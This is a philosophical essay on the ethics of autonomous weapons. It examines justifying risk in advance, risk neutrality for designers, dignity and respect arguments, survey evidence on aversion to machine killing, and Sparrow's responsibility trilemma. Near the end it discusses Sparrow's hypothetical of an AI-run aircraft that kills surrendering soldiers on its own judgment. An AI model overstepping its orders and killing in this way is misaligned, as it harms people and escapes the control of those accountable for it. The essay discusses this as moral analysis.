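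One objection is that the doctor's ignorance should make no difference. A fully informed doctor would refuse to give the drug in every possible case, so an uninformed doctor who knows this should refuse as well. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve defend a general principle of this kind. Francis and Karhu answer by dividing the drug into three, one for each patient. Ali's drug halves his risk of death and affects nobody else, so a doctor may give it to him, just as a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would probably die without it. The same is true of Bianca's drug and Annabelle's. Giving all three has the same result as giving the original drug, so giving the original drug must be permissible too.

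This is a good argument for the medical robot. Francis and Karhu claim only that being in everyone's prior interest gives an act some justification, not that it always makes the act permissible. They mention a machine that would kill healthy people selected at random and use their organs to save several others. It might improve everyone's chances of survival, but most people would find it abhorrent.

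Even that partial justification disappears if the patients who might die are not the ones who might benefit. Suppose the three patients are healthy, and a drug would kill one of them at random while saving two people in the next ward. The programmer still wouldn't know who would die, but that does nothing to justify raising each patient's risk of death from zero to one-third for the benefit of others.

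Weapons often resemble this altered case more than the original. A programmer may not know which civilians will die but will often know their country or district, and the commander usually knows more. Wood argues in a 2026 article that weapons which attack without human oversight can still be permissible, because the people who deploy them set operational limits and targeting parameters in advance. If he is right, those people also know roughly which civilians they are putting at risk. A commander who confines a drone to one village, for example, has chosen to put the civilians there at risk.

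Programmers and commanders can also be to blame for different things. In an example Francis and Karhu adapt from Robert Sparrow, programmers let a weapon select targets liberally on the explicit understanding that the military will use it only where there are no civilians. If the military then sends it into a populated area, the fault presumably lies with the military. The programmers' ignorance of who would die does not excuse a commander who could see that the area was populated.

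The argument from ignorance works better for a weapon that protects the people it endangers. Suppose that enemy missiles would kill 500 residents of a city during a war, and that an automatic interceptor would stop all the missiles but kill 100 residents with falling debris. If everyone in the city faced the same risks, the interceptor would cut each resident's risk of being killed by 80 percent. The designers could justify it to every resident, even if a gunner might not be permitted to fire when he knew that doing so would kill a particular woman. A foreign army could give the same justification to the civilians it attacks only if its weapons lowered the risk to each of them.

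### Whether each shot needs its own justification

Johann Frick, whose vaccine example supported judging risks beforehand, would not accept every program that passes this test. His *Decomposition Test* divides a procedure into stages. If a stage involves an action by a person, or by a machine standing in for one, that action must be justifiable to everyone at the time it happens. The machine's attack on a particular civilian would then have to be justifiable to that civilian, even if deploying the machine was justified.

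Frick's example is a process that picks ten of 100 paraplegic children by lottery, performs lethal experiments on them and uses the results to cure the other 90. Each child might reasonably prefer a 90 per cent chance of a cure and a 10 per cent chance of death to the certainty of living with paraplegia, but starting the process seems wrong. Frick thinks this is because the process could not be justified to the ten children once the lottery had picked them. Francis and Karhu change the example so that pressing a button kills ten random children at once, and doctors then use their bodies for research to which none of the children had objected. No later stage harms anyone, but pressing the button seems just as wrong. The Decomposition Test therefore doesn't explain what was wrong with the original process.

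Their own view is that people must justify programming and deploying a machine, and that once they have done so, there may be no further human act to justify when it kills. This is plausible for a missile that nobody can recall, but less so for a drone whose supervisor can see that it is following a farmer and can abort the attack. The supervisor's failure to abort is a human act or omission at the time of the killing, and it needs its own justification.

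The abort button also creates a difficulty in the case of the medical robot. If someone could stop the robot once the stage was known, it seems they should, and then there would be no point in programming it to give the drug. Francis and Karhu consider restricting their claim to machines that nobody can override. They recognise that this gives programmers a reason to rule out overrides, although there may be practical reasons to allow them. Those reasons are very strong for weapons, since an override can save someone the classifier has mistaken for a fighter. An army should not be able to make a doubtful weapon permissible by removing its abort button.

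They also suggest that a fair procedure may give people a reason to accept its result. If ten people draw lots for unequal shares, it may be right to follow the draw even if an equal division would otherwise have been better. Each of them had the same chance of a larger share, but civilians under a foreign army's drones have usually not had a fair chance of gaining anything. The army therefore can't ignore an obvious mistake on the grounds that it gave everyone a fair chance beforehand.

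### One decision or thousands

Programmers also decide on a larger scale than soldiers do. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks on whose behalf a machine chooses if it can't be morally responsible for its choices. It may act as a *moral proxy* for a low-level agent, such as its user or the person it replaces, or for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, who can control many machines at once. Thoma calls the difficulty of deciding between these the *moral proxy problem*.

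People are often cautious about single risks. In one of Thoma's cases, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it is certain to save one person, or to another where it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks it neither irrational nor immoral to prefer the first. If a designer must make the same choice for 100 independent cases, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. Insisting on the certain rescue then seems unreasonable. Thoma concludes that machines acting for designers should be *risk neutral*, meaning that they should choose the option with the best average outcome, while machines acting for individual users may need to be more cautious.

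An invented case shows how this could affect a permitted error rate. A mortar crew is hiding in one of two similar buildings and will kill one civilian before it moves on. A missile could stop it, but if the software picks the wrong building, the missile will kill nine residents and the mortar will still kill its victim, so ten civilians will die. With an error rate of eight per cent, the outcomes are as follows.

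| Number of decisions | Deaths if the force always holds fire | Deaths if it always fires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 92% chance of none, 8% chance of 10 |
| 1,000, independent of one another | 1,000 | 800 on average, with about a 1% chance of more than 1,000 |

Firing results in fewer deaths on average than not firing if the error rate is below ten per cent. A designer who sets the rule for 1,000 attacks and considers only total deaths would therefore permit firing at any rate below that. A lieutenant who expects to make the choice once might refuse to fire unless the error rate was below five per cent, because she would accept more deaths on average to avoid a disaster. She would then reject a weapon that errs eight per cent of the time, which the designer would allow. Both would set stricter limits if they considered killing civilians worse than failing to save them.

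The designer's limit is sometimes stricter than the individual's. Suppose that one in 100 of the cars that ignore a signal to stop at a checkpoint carries a bomb that will kill 50 people. A sentry who faces one such car might shoot the driver to rule out a massacre, although the driver is 99 per cent likely to be innocent. If sentries did this to 1,000 drivers, they would kill about 990 innocent people. Letting the cars through would lead to about 500 deaths on average. A cautious sentry would therefore kill more innocent people than a risk-neutral designer would allow.

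Thoma's figures, like those in the table, assume that the outcomes are independent, but copies of one program can share a fault. In the worst case, there is an eight per cent chance that a fault sends every missile in the mortar example to the wrong building, killing 10,000 people, and a 92 per cent chance that every missile hits the right one. The average is still 800 deaths, but the designer has at least as much reason for caution as the lieutenant. An eight per cent error rate might justify the looser limit if the errors were independent, but not if one fault caused them all.

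For self-driving cars, some writers have proposed letting users choose their own ethical settings. Thoma adds that if reasonable people disagree about how cautious to be, these could include a setting for risk. She finds the idea promising as a way for regulators to stay neutral between users' values, though it may lead to results that are almost certainly worse overall. The idea is much less attractive for weapons, because the lieutenant's setting would mainly determine the risk to other people, and respect for her values does not entitle her to choose a higher risk for them.

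Thoma also worries that having machines act for high-level agents would transfer decisions from individuals to companies and governments. The change would be smaller in an army, where generals already write rules of engagement for thousands of soldiers. She deliberately sets aside how risks are distributed among the people affected, and a limit that minimises total deaths could still distribute risks unfairly.

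### Harm without a human agent

In Francis and Karhu's examples, programming becomes permissible because of what people know or how they will behave. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert raises the stranger possibility that delegating an act to a machine might remove part of what made it wrong.

Eggert assumes that existing machines have neither rights nor duties in any conventional sense. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, likewise denies that present AI systems are moral agents. On the usual view, someone violates a right by failing in a duty, so if a machine has no duties, it is unclear how a civilian it kills has had her rights violated. The obvious answer is that the people who designed or activated the weapon failed in their duties to her, but Eggert is concerned that some machines may act so independently that nobody can trace the harm to a human failure.

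Eggert considers three ways to deal with such cases and finds none satisfactory. One is to treat the victim as merely unlucky, as if lightning had struck her, but this ignores her right not to be killed. Another is to accept Thomson's earlier view that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. But, as Jeff McMahan pointed out, a falling boulder or a charging tiger is not subject to moral constraints and so can't violate anyone's rights. The third is to program the machine to behave as if it had duties. Eggert objects that it still wouldn't understand them or care about acting rightly, and she thinks we owe it to one another to entrust moral decisions to agents who can do both.

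Her puzzle is less troubling when a force has measured its weapon's error rate and accepted it. The people who approved the weapon knew that it would kill civilians, and they had duties to those civilians whether or not the weapon had any. They can't excuse themselves by saying that the machine acted independently, because they chose to use a machine that would. The puzzle is more serious when a weapon behaves in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

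Eggert also argues that rules made for people do not simply transfer to machines, and that the rules for weapons should be considerably stricter. Soldiers often have partial excuses, such as duress or poor information, while a weapon can't be excused because it can't be blamed. But an excuse doesn't make an act permissible. If a frightened soldier shoots a child, we may not blame him much, but he still wasn't permitted to do it. The Reduction to Acts Thesis concerns only what is permissible, so it would already forbid programming a weapon to do the same. Her example of self-driving cars doesn't damage the thesis either. She suggests that a driver may favour his own life while a state regulating cars must treat everyone's life equally, but the thesis already refers to an impartial person.

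Her most disturbing suggestion is what she calls the *Problem of Perverting Permissibility*. Many people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, even if this would save five others. Part of the reason may be that pushing him expresses an attitude, that of treating the man as a means. A robot has no such attitude. If that attitude made the act impermissible, perhaps the robot would be permitted to push him, and then it is hard to see why it would be wrong to station the robot on the bridge. A commander who may not use civilians in some way himself could apparently make it permissible by having a machine do it.

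Eggert presents this as a worry rather than a permission, and she questions whether it even makes sense to call an act permissible for a machine. She suggests avoiding the problem by focusing on the potential victims' rights, for example by programming weapons never to kill civilians. This is sensible as a rule about whom to target, but if it means that no civilian may ever be killed, it would forbid any weapon that sometimes makes mistakes, so a force couldn't use it to decide which error rate to accept.

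Other philosophers suggest why the victim's rights matter whoever does the pushing. Philosophy News' *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral*, a repost from the blog Philosophy, et cetera, quotes Kieran Setiya's view that if you should not harm one person to benefit others, you should not want anyone else to do so either. The post describes a bystander who would never push the man himself but shouts encouragement to somebody who might. He seems to have missed the point of his own principle, as does an engineer who builds a robot to do the pushing. Bruns (2021) likewise grounds such constraints in people's moral standing, which a victim has regardless of who or what kills him.

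Some philosophers still hold that constraints are essentially limits on what each agent may do. Even on that view, a commander who sends a machine to terrorise civilians gains little by delegating, because his own intention still matters morally, as it does under the doctrine of double effect.

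## Objections to machines deciding at any error rate

Delegating a killing to a machine may remove none of the things that make it wrong, and could add another. Many people feel that it does add one, even if the machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant" and said that international law should prohibit them. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, warns that disgust is an unreliable guide to ethics, because people can be disgusted by harmless things and not by harmful ones. The feeling therefore needs a supporting argument to count as an objection.

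### A test for principled objections

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins separate objections that hold at any error rate from complaints about accuracy. They call an objection *deontological* if it would still count against using autonomous weapons even if the weapons achieved a just cause with the fewest casualties among civilians and both sides' soldiers. Noel Sharkey's doubt that a machine could recognise a civilian is not deontological, because better technology would answer it.

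An objection can count against a weapon without ruling it out. Skerker and colleagues leave open whether deontological concerns outweigh the benefits of using machines, but a military force would need an answer to choose between machines and soldiers. Suppose its soldiers would wrongfully kill 40 people in a campaign and its machines would kill 20. If the objection to machines is absolute, the force must send the soldiers and accept 20 more wrongful deaths. If the objection matters less than preventing those 20 deaths, the force may send the machines, and the objection would change the choice only when the two death tolls were close.

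Two farmers, Ana and Berta, are each carrying a hoe. A soldier mistakes Ana's for a rifle and shoots her, and an autonomous weapon makes the same mistake with Berta's and shoots her. The soldier's unit and the weapon have the same error rate, and the people in charge of each took the same care. Nobody honoured either woman's right to life. If machines should not decide at any error rate, for reasons to do with victims like Berta, then she should have a complaint that Ana lacks.

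### Respect for the person attacked

In *War and Massacre* (1972), Thomas Nagel argued that hostility towards a person must be a response to something about that person. A soldier may fire at a man because the man is fighting, but may not starve the man's village to weaken him, because that attacks him through the ordinary lives of other people. Nagel also objected to weapons that attack "the men, not the soldier", by causing more suffering than is needed to stop them from fighting.

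Robert Sparrow, who is better known for arguing that nobody could answer for a killer robot's crimes, later used Nagel's idea against autonomous weapons. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Killing in war is compatible with respect for the enemy only if an interpersonal relationship exists between attacker and target.
2. In that relationship, the attacker recognises the target as a person and acknowledges what makes him a legitimate target.
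3. An autonomous weapon cannot recognise or acknowledge anything in this sense, and when it selects a target, nobody else does so either.
4. So nobody stands in the required relationship to the people it kills.
5. So using it is profoundly disrespectful to them, however accurate it is.

The best reply concerns the third premise. A missile's guidance system cannot respect anyone, yet few people think it breaks the relationship between the officer who fires the missile and the people it hits. If an autonomous weapon is a more elaborate missile, whoever launches it has the same relationship to its victims. Only a machine that was a moral agent could break that relationship, and such a machine could presumably recognise its targets as people. Skerker and colleagues note that Sparrow himself acknowledges this difficulty.

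Sparrow could answer that an officer who fires a missile usually knows what he is attacking. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon into a trench full of enemy soldiers may know this too, but one who lets it search a city for a week knows only which signs it looks for. Sparrow's argument is therefore more convincing the longer and more widely a weapon searches. But that makes it an objection to a way of using weapons rather than to machines making the decision, and it would apply equally to artillery firing blindly into a district where somebody has reported fighters.

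Two of the three philosophers had argued earlier that using autonomous weapons might show more respect than using ordinary ones, because a weapon that was better at telling civilians from combatants would spare more civilians. Sparrow replied that one cannot judge respect for the people a weapon attacks by counting the people it spares. He seems right. He also claimed that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves, like poison gas. Skerker and colleagues find this unconvincing, since gas and napalm got their reputation by causing gratuitous suffering, which autonomous weapons need not do.

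The kind of respect Nagel describes would have done little for Ana. The soldier mistook her, a farmer, for a fighter. He responded to a feature that would have made her a legitimate target, but she did not have it. At most, her death differs from Berta's in that somebody looked at her first.

### A contract between soldiers

Skerker and colleagues think that Sparrow noticed a real problem but misunderstood its source. They suggest that soldiers on opposing sides are bound by something like a contract. Each soldier gives up his right not to be attacked and gains permission to attack the other side. But he gives up that right only for attackers who can understand moral reasons and the value of human life. They argue that a machine cannot understand these because it has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality. An officer cannot transfer his permission to something incapable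 of holding it, so if he deploys an autonomous weapon, he breaks the contract and wrongs the enemy soldiers it kills.

If enemy soldiers keep their right not to be killed by a machine, then a weapon that killed 99 of them and one civilian would have caused 100 wrongful deaths rather than just one. Making the classifier better at telling soldiers from civilians would not make killing the soldiers any less wrongful.

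It would make no difference to Berta, however, because civilians are not parties to the contract and have not given up their right to anyone. She and Ana therefore have the same complaint. The most developed argument in this group applies only to soldiers and adds nothing to the case against killing civilians by mistake.

Even for soldiers, the contract is open to doubt. Skerker and colleagues model it on volunteers and set aside the more complex case of conscripts. They present it as an explanation of why people find killer robots grotesque, and do not expect to persuade anyone who rejects the equal standing of soldiers on both sides. A harder problem is that, by their own test, soldiers negotiating such a contract would have an excellent reason to let machines into it if machines caused the fewest casualties on every side.

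### Killing for the right reasons

Someone can kill the right person for a terrible reason. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, imagine a racist who joins a just war because it allows him to kill people he hates. He obeys every rule and attacks only legitimate targets, but there still seems to be something wrong with sending him. They draw on this thought to argue against machines:

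1. Those who kill in war should do so for the right reasons, besides killing the right people.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.
3. Machines have no such states.
4. So a machine never kills for the right reasons, even if it always kills the right people.
5. So there is a moral reason not to let it kill, however accurate it is.

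The first premise has a long history. Augustine and Aquinas cared about the state of a soldier's will as well as his conduct. Anyone who agrees with T. M. Scanlon that motives rarely affect whether an act is permissible will reject the premise. Even those who accept it face the problem, which Purves and Jenkins themselves later set out with Skerker, that a machine unable to act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either.

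The conclusion depends on whether the first premise forbids killing from an evil motive or requires every killing to have a good one. Suppose that, of 100 soldiers, 70 fire to protect other people, 20 because they were told to, and 10 because they enjoy it. Replacing them all with machines would remove the 10 violations of a rule against evil motives, but it would raise violations of a rule requiring good motives from 30 to 100. Skerker and colleagues add that if most soldiers acted from evil motives, anyone concerned about wrong reasons would have to welcome the machines.

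When a machine selects the target, the people who build and launch the weapon still have reasons, just as a person who fires a rifle has reasons even though the bullet has none. A defender of the argument must therefore show that the right reasons have to be present when the victim is selected, not merely when a person starts the attack.

The soldier shot Ana because she seemed about to shoot his friends. He was mistaken, but his reason was about her. When the machine killed Berta, nobody had even a mistaken reason for killing her in particular. This may be her best ground for a complaint that Ana doesn't have.

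But it is hard to say why a mistaken reason is better for the victim than none. People who need a reason may be slower to kill, though the error rate, which is the same for both women, already includes that protection. The soldier might also be able to justify himself to Ana by mentioning something about her, while the weapon's owners could tell Berta only that she resembled the people they wanted to kill. But an honest soldier would have to tell Ana much the same thing. And if he had hated her people and used the hoe as an excuse, Ana would have a serious complaint that Berta could not make about the weapon.

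### Dignity and deciding afresh

The best-known version of the dignity argument comes from Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings. He wrote that a machine, "bloodless and without morality or mortality", cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force, even if it is more accurate than people are. The philosopher Peter Asaro made a related argument about the deliberation that a lethal decision requires. Together their points support the following argument:

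1. Nobody may treat a person as a mere object.
2. To kill someone without treating him as an object, a decision-maker must understand what taking a life means and deliberate about that particular life.
3. A machine handles people as data, understands nothing about death and offers its victims no one to appeal to.
4. So to let a machine decide is to treat its victims as objects.
5. So it violates their dignity at any error rate.

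Critics argue that dignity is too vague to settle anything. Leveringhaus points out that people appeal to it both for and against physician-assisted suicide. He adds that combatants have no claim against intentional attack during combat, and less protection than civilians against being used as instruments, so it is unclear which of their claims an attack by a machine would violate. Programming a weapon to massacre civilians would violate their dignity, but so would bombing them for the same purpose. Another philosopher, Dieter Birnbacher, argues that it may not matter to the victim whether a person or a machine does the killing.

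The law scholar Kevin Jon Heller attacks the third and fourth premises more directly in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that autonomous weapons do not decide anything, because they only carry out targeting rules that people have given them. When such a weapon kills, a human has already decided to kill by choosing which kinds of people and objects it will attack. Heller thinks it ironic that critics who object to machines because they are not human describe them as if they made decisions like humans.

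This reply shows that a human made a decision, but it may not be the decision Heyns wanted. He thought a human should "decide afresh" each time, and choosing a category in advance does not meet that demand. Much ordinary warfare does not meet it either. An artillery crew that shells a position decides nothing about the individuals in it and may never learn who they were. Someone who accepts Heyns's demand should object to the crew's conduct as well.

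Heller's larger complaint is that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, is unaffected by fear or anger, and reliably acts on his conclusions. He cites decades of psychological research on how far real people fall short of this, especially when in danger. The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender did make a fresh decision every time, but it is hard to see how they did justice to the gravity of taking a life.

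A defender can reply that dignity sets a standard for soldiers, whether or not they usually meet it, and that soldiers sometimes do while a machine never could. This partly answers Heller, because people are still owed something even when others widely fail to provide it. But the soldier who shot Ana in a moment of fear did not deliberate about the value of her life, so if both women were owed deliberation, neither received it.

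Berta's complaint would be stronger at a checkpoint, where she could put down the hoe, raise her hands and shout that she was a farmer. Engineers can program a weapon to respond to raised hands, and a soldier may not listen, so her chance of survival could be the same with either. But people value a hearing partly for its own sake. A defendant would resent being convicted by a program that never heard her case, even if it made no more mistakes than a jury. Being able to address someone who understands may matter in the same way. This argument applies only to attacks in which a soldier would have been close enough to listen, which excludes most bombing and shelling by human crews.

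### The power to hold fire

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could have shot him, and didn't, partly because of the trousers. The man was a legitimate target, so sparing him was not the correction of a mistake. Leveringhaus has built an argument on this human ability to reconsider:

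1. A person who has decided to kill can change his mind until the moment he fires, even if he is permitted to go ahead.
2. That ability is a morally valuable part of how people fight.
3. A weapon that operates without supervision replaces human agency with artificial agency at the point where it uses force, so nobody can then revise the decision to kill.
4. So there is a moral reason not to use such a weapon, even against legitimate targets.

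Leveringhaus's argument does not depend on machines making mistakes, and it explains why it might matter that no person is present at the moment of killing. But established weapons can also make a decision irreversible. A gunner who feels pity after firing a shell cannot call it back. Conversely, if a supervisor can watch an autonomous weapon and abort its attack, a person can still decide not to kill. Leveringhaus now accepts that neither his own argument nor the arguments from dignity and responsibility show autonomous weapons to be morally repugnant. He considers them problematic at present because they are unpredictable.

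A person who is free to depart from a decision to kill is also free to depart from a decision not to. Leveringhaus mentions Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, an American soldier who left his base in Afghanistan without authorisation and went on a shooting rampage. Prosecutors charged him with murdering 17 civilians. Heller makes a similar point about compassion. He thinks stress and anger in combat do far more harm than compassion does good, that compassion itself sometimes leads to bad results, and that soldiers can obey the law of war without it.

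In an invented example, soldiers encounter 1,000 civilians and wrongly take 30 for fighters. They are about to shoot all 30, but hold fire in ten cases out of hesitation or pity and kill the other 20. A machine encountering the same number of civilians wrongly flags 20 and kills them all. The civilians are equally safe in both cases, because the soldiers spare some of the people they misidentify but misidentify more people than the machine does. It can be said on behalf of Berta, whom the machine killed, that nobody could have spared her at the last moment, though she was no more likely to die than Ana, whom the soldiers killed.

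The enemy soldier Orwell chose not to shoot had no right to be spared either, which is why we call Orwell's choice mercy. If a force uses machines, future soldiers in that enemy's position lose a chance of mercy, but this does not seem to infringe anyone's rights. The loss would be a reason to prefer human soldiers when other things are equal, but it would be odd to insist on them if that led to many more deaths.

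A more serious worry is that machines would carry out an atrocity that soldiers might refuse to commit. A government that wants to massacre people now needs the cooperation of many soldiers, some of whom may disobey. That could be an excellent reason to restrict autonomous weapons, but it fails the test for principled objections. It concerns how many people governments would kill unjustly, and the test assumes that the weapons serve a just cause with the fewest casualties.

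### Whether people object to the errors or to the machine

Opinion polls have long shown opposition to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports a December 2020 online poll in 28 countries, in which 62 per cent of respondents opposed the weapons and 21 per cent supported them. A campaign for a ban, co-founded by Human Rights Watch, commissioned the poll. Of those opposed, about 66 per cent said that the weapons would cross a moral line, and 42 per cent worried about technical failures. Such a poll cannot distinguish an objection to machines from an objection to errors or a dislike of war.

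In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies, covering driving, legal, medical and military decisions among others, in which participants disliked machines making these decisions even when the results were good. The aversion was linked to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel, which resembles the philosophers' arguments about reasons and respect. But a good result from one decision does not tell participants that a machine makes fewer mistakes than people do.

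In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested that difference on 999 American adults in June 2022. Participants read about a UN-mandated operation against the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The commander suspected there was a training camp in a village and could attack it with a drone flown by a remote pilot or with an autonomous one. Either might mistake civilians for insurgents. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about that risk, then asked which drone the commander should use.

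| What participants learned about the risk of misidentification | Participants | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 216 | 7% |
| The same for both drones | 202 | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | 188 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 204 | about 66% |

The last three percentages follow from the reported odds ratios. The *odds* of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who don't, so 7 per cent means odds of about 0.075. Learning that the risks were equal multiplied the odds by 2.01, to about 0.15, which corresponds to 13 per cent. Learning that the autonomous drone was somewhat safer multiplied them by a further factor of 10.24. The further increase in the last row was too small to distinguish from chance.

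The second row comes close to the comparison between Ana and Berta. People who believed the figures and cared only about errors should have been indifferent between the drones, so about half might have picked each. Instead, about 87 per cent chose the human pilot. Yet a modest advantage in accuracy was enough to produce a majority for the machine. For many Americans, the objection to machines seems to decide the choice when error rates are equal, but a fairly small reduction in mistaken killings can outweigh it.

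About a third of respondents still chose the pilot when the autonomous drone was much safer. Some may think machines should not kill at any error rate, while others may not have believed the figures. A separate survey of 300 people supports the second explanation. Given no information about risk, they estimated a 55 per cent chance of misidentification for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. But those who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the pilot, so doubts about the autonomous drone's accuracy do not fully explain the preference.

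To test the dignity argument, the researchers also asked 836 of the same people a month later whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated method of execution would more seriously violate prisoners' dignity. People who agreed more strongly were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but this link was not statistically significant among those who had learned that the autonomous drone was safer.

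In another survey of 1,037 people, 41 per cent considered it less ethical for the computer program to kill someone than for the pilot, but 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity. No participant in the main experiment used the word "dignity" when explaining their choices in their own words, although some wanted "human hands" to do any killing or said that computers lack compassion. Heyns may have described a widespread feeling in terms that few people would use. Telling participants that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference to their choices.

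### Results from other countries

Americans who read about Boko Haram might have been unusually willing to use any weapon that worked. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka therefore joined Anja Dahlmann in a further experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, which they report in *Mind over Metal*. They varied the risk of misidentification and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people responded similarly to information about risk in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Support was higher in China than elsewhere.

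In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States, to measure principled opposition to autonomous weapons (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). Respondents said how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. They also rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to operating a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

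The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Principled opposition had almost no association with support for the six uses taken together, but it had a clearly negative association with support for the autonomous system. The standardised coefficient was −0.17, meaning that people one standard deviation more opposed in principle rated the system 0.17 units lower on the scale used for the comparison. The belief that AI benefits society had a coefficient of 0.74.

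The association is surprisingly weak for people who supposedly believe that machines must never make such decisions. This may be partly because the question described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive one would have produced a stronger association. Some respondents may also tend to agree with any survey statement, which would help explain the odd result that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. The survey did not vary error rates, so it cannot show how many mistaken deaths its respondents would accept to keep a person in control.

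### What attitudes can show about permissibility

None of these results proves that autonomous weapons are acceptable when they make fewer errors, because a majority can be wrong about what is permissible. The American experiment also did not measure whether people thought the strikes were permissible. A participant might think both drone strikes wrong and still choose the less deadly one, particularly since the researchers required people who answered "neither" to pick a drone anyway. Another might prefer the pilot but see nothing wrong with using the machine.

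Sparrow cited surveys to support his claim that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves, so his argument depends partly on why people object to them. If much of the public's aversion comes from a belief that the weapons kill more civilians, it gives little support to an objection that is supposed to hold even when they kill fewer. The preference for a pilot even when the stated error rates are the same is better evidence for Sparrow. It suggests that people see some value in a human decision, though it doesn't show whether they are right or how many lives that value is worth.

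Public opinion may also matter legally. The Martens Clause, a provision in the 1977 Additional Protocols, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners cite polls as evidence of those dictates. Lawyers disagree about how to interpret the clause. If it does refer to public opinion, improvements in the machines' accuracy could weaken a ban that relied on it, as Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka warn.

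Simpson and Müller expect the aversion to fade as people become familiar with the weapons. The evidence so far is mixed. *Adopting AI* (2023) examined American opinion in 2018 and 2020 on autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of these technologies, except for weapons, and opposition to the military uses grew slightly between the two surveys. Many states also agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997, even though armies had used them for decades.

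Even if Simpson and Müller's prediction is right, it would not show that the aversion is mistaken. People can get used to wrong practices, as many did to the bombing of cities in the Second World War, and can remain disgusted by things that harm nobody. To discredit the aversion, a critic would have to show that it depends on a false belief, such as an exaggerated estimate of how often the machine errs.

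The surveys also asked people who are mostly not at risk. Jungherr and colleagues did not include Ukraine or any other country where fighting was going on. The Americans in the first experiment judged an attack on a village in Nigeria, where the drone might mistake Nigerian civilians for insurgents. If the fairness of a risk depends on whether it can be justified to each person who bears it, the villagers' opinions matter more than those of the 999 Americans. Some villagers might refuse to let a machine decide whether they live, while others might want whichever drone was less likely to kill them.

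## Who sets the permitted rate and who answers for the deaths

People who live under a foreign army's drones have no say in how often those drones may kill by mistake. When a drone does kill someone by mistake, the victim's family can at least ask who is responsible. Robert Sparrow thought that nobody would be responsible if the machine were sufficiently autonomous, and that this was reason enough not to use it.

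### Sparrow's trilemma

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine has registered the surrender and kills the soldiers anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many troops. A pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should face trial here, and finds something wrong with every answer:

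1. Fighting justly requires that somebody can properly answer for the deaths in a war, and above all for the deaths of civilians.
2. The designers cannot answer for what the machine does, because they built it to learn and to make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot answer for it, because his orders influenced the machine's choice without determining it.
4. The machine cannot answer for it, because nobody can punish a thing that does not suffer.
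5. So nobody can answer for these deaths, and it is wrong to use a weapon that typically causes them.

Sparrow defends the first premise as the least that respect for an enemy requires. He argues that grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided that someone should die, and why. He accepts that every war includes some deaths for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes such deaths normal.

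An army could declare the commander responsible for whatever the machine does. Sparrow thinks this would move the injustice from the victims to the commander, who would risk punishment for something he did not control. Building a machine that could suffer, and so be punished, would not help either. We would then have to care about its destruction as we care about a soldier's death, and there would be no point in sending it to war instead of a soldier.

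Two concessions limit Sparrow's argument. He accepts that if the manufacturer has disclosed that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. He also accepts that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it is somewhat unpredictable, the commander answers for its mistakes, as he would for artillery shells that land off target. Both concessions cover a force that has measured its weapon's error rate and used it anyway. The trilemma therefore applies only to machines that in some sense choose for themselves, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia, which had a stored list of objects to recognise, does not seem to have been one. A paper from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, HCSS (2025), goes further, arguing that the unpredictability of self-learning weapons leaves no gap in moral responsibility, even if it leaves one in law.

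### The comparison with child soldiers

Sparrow's best support for the trilemma is a comparison with child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes his own decisions, so the adults who sent him do not fully control him, but he is too young to be responsible for what he does. Sparrow adds that the problem has little to do with reliability, because a child assassin might be more likely than a bomb to kill the right person.

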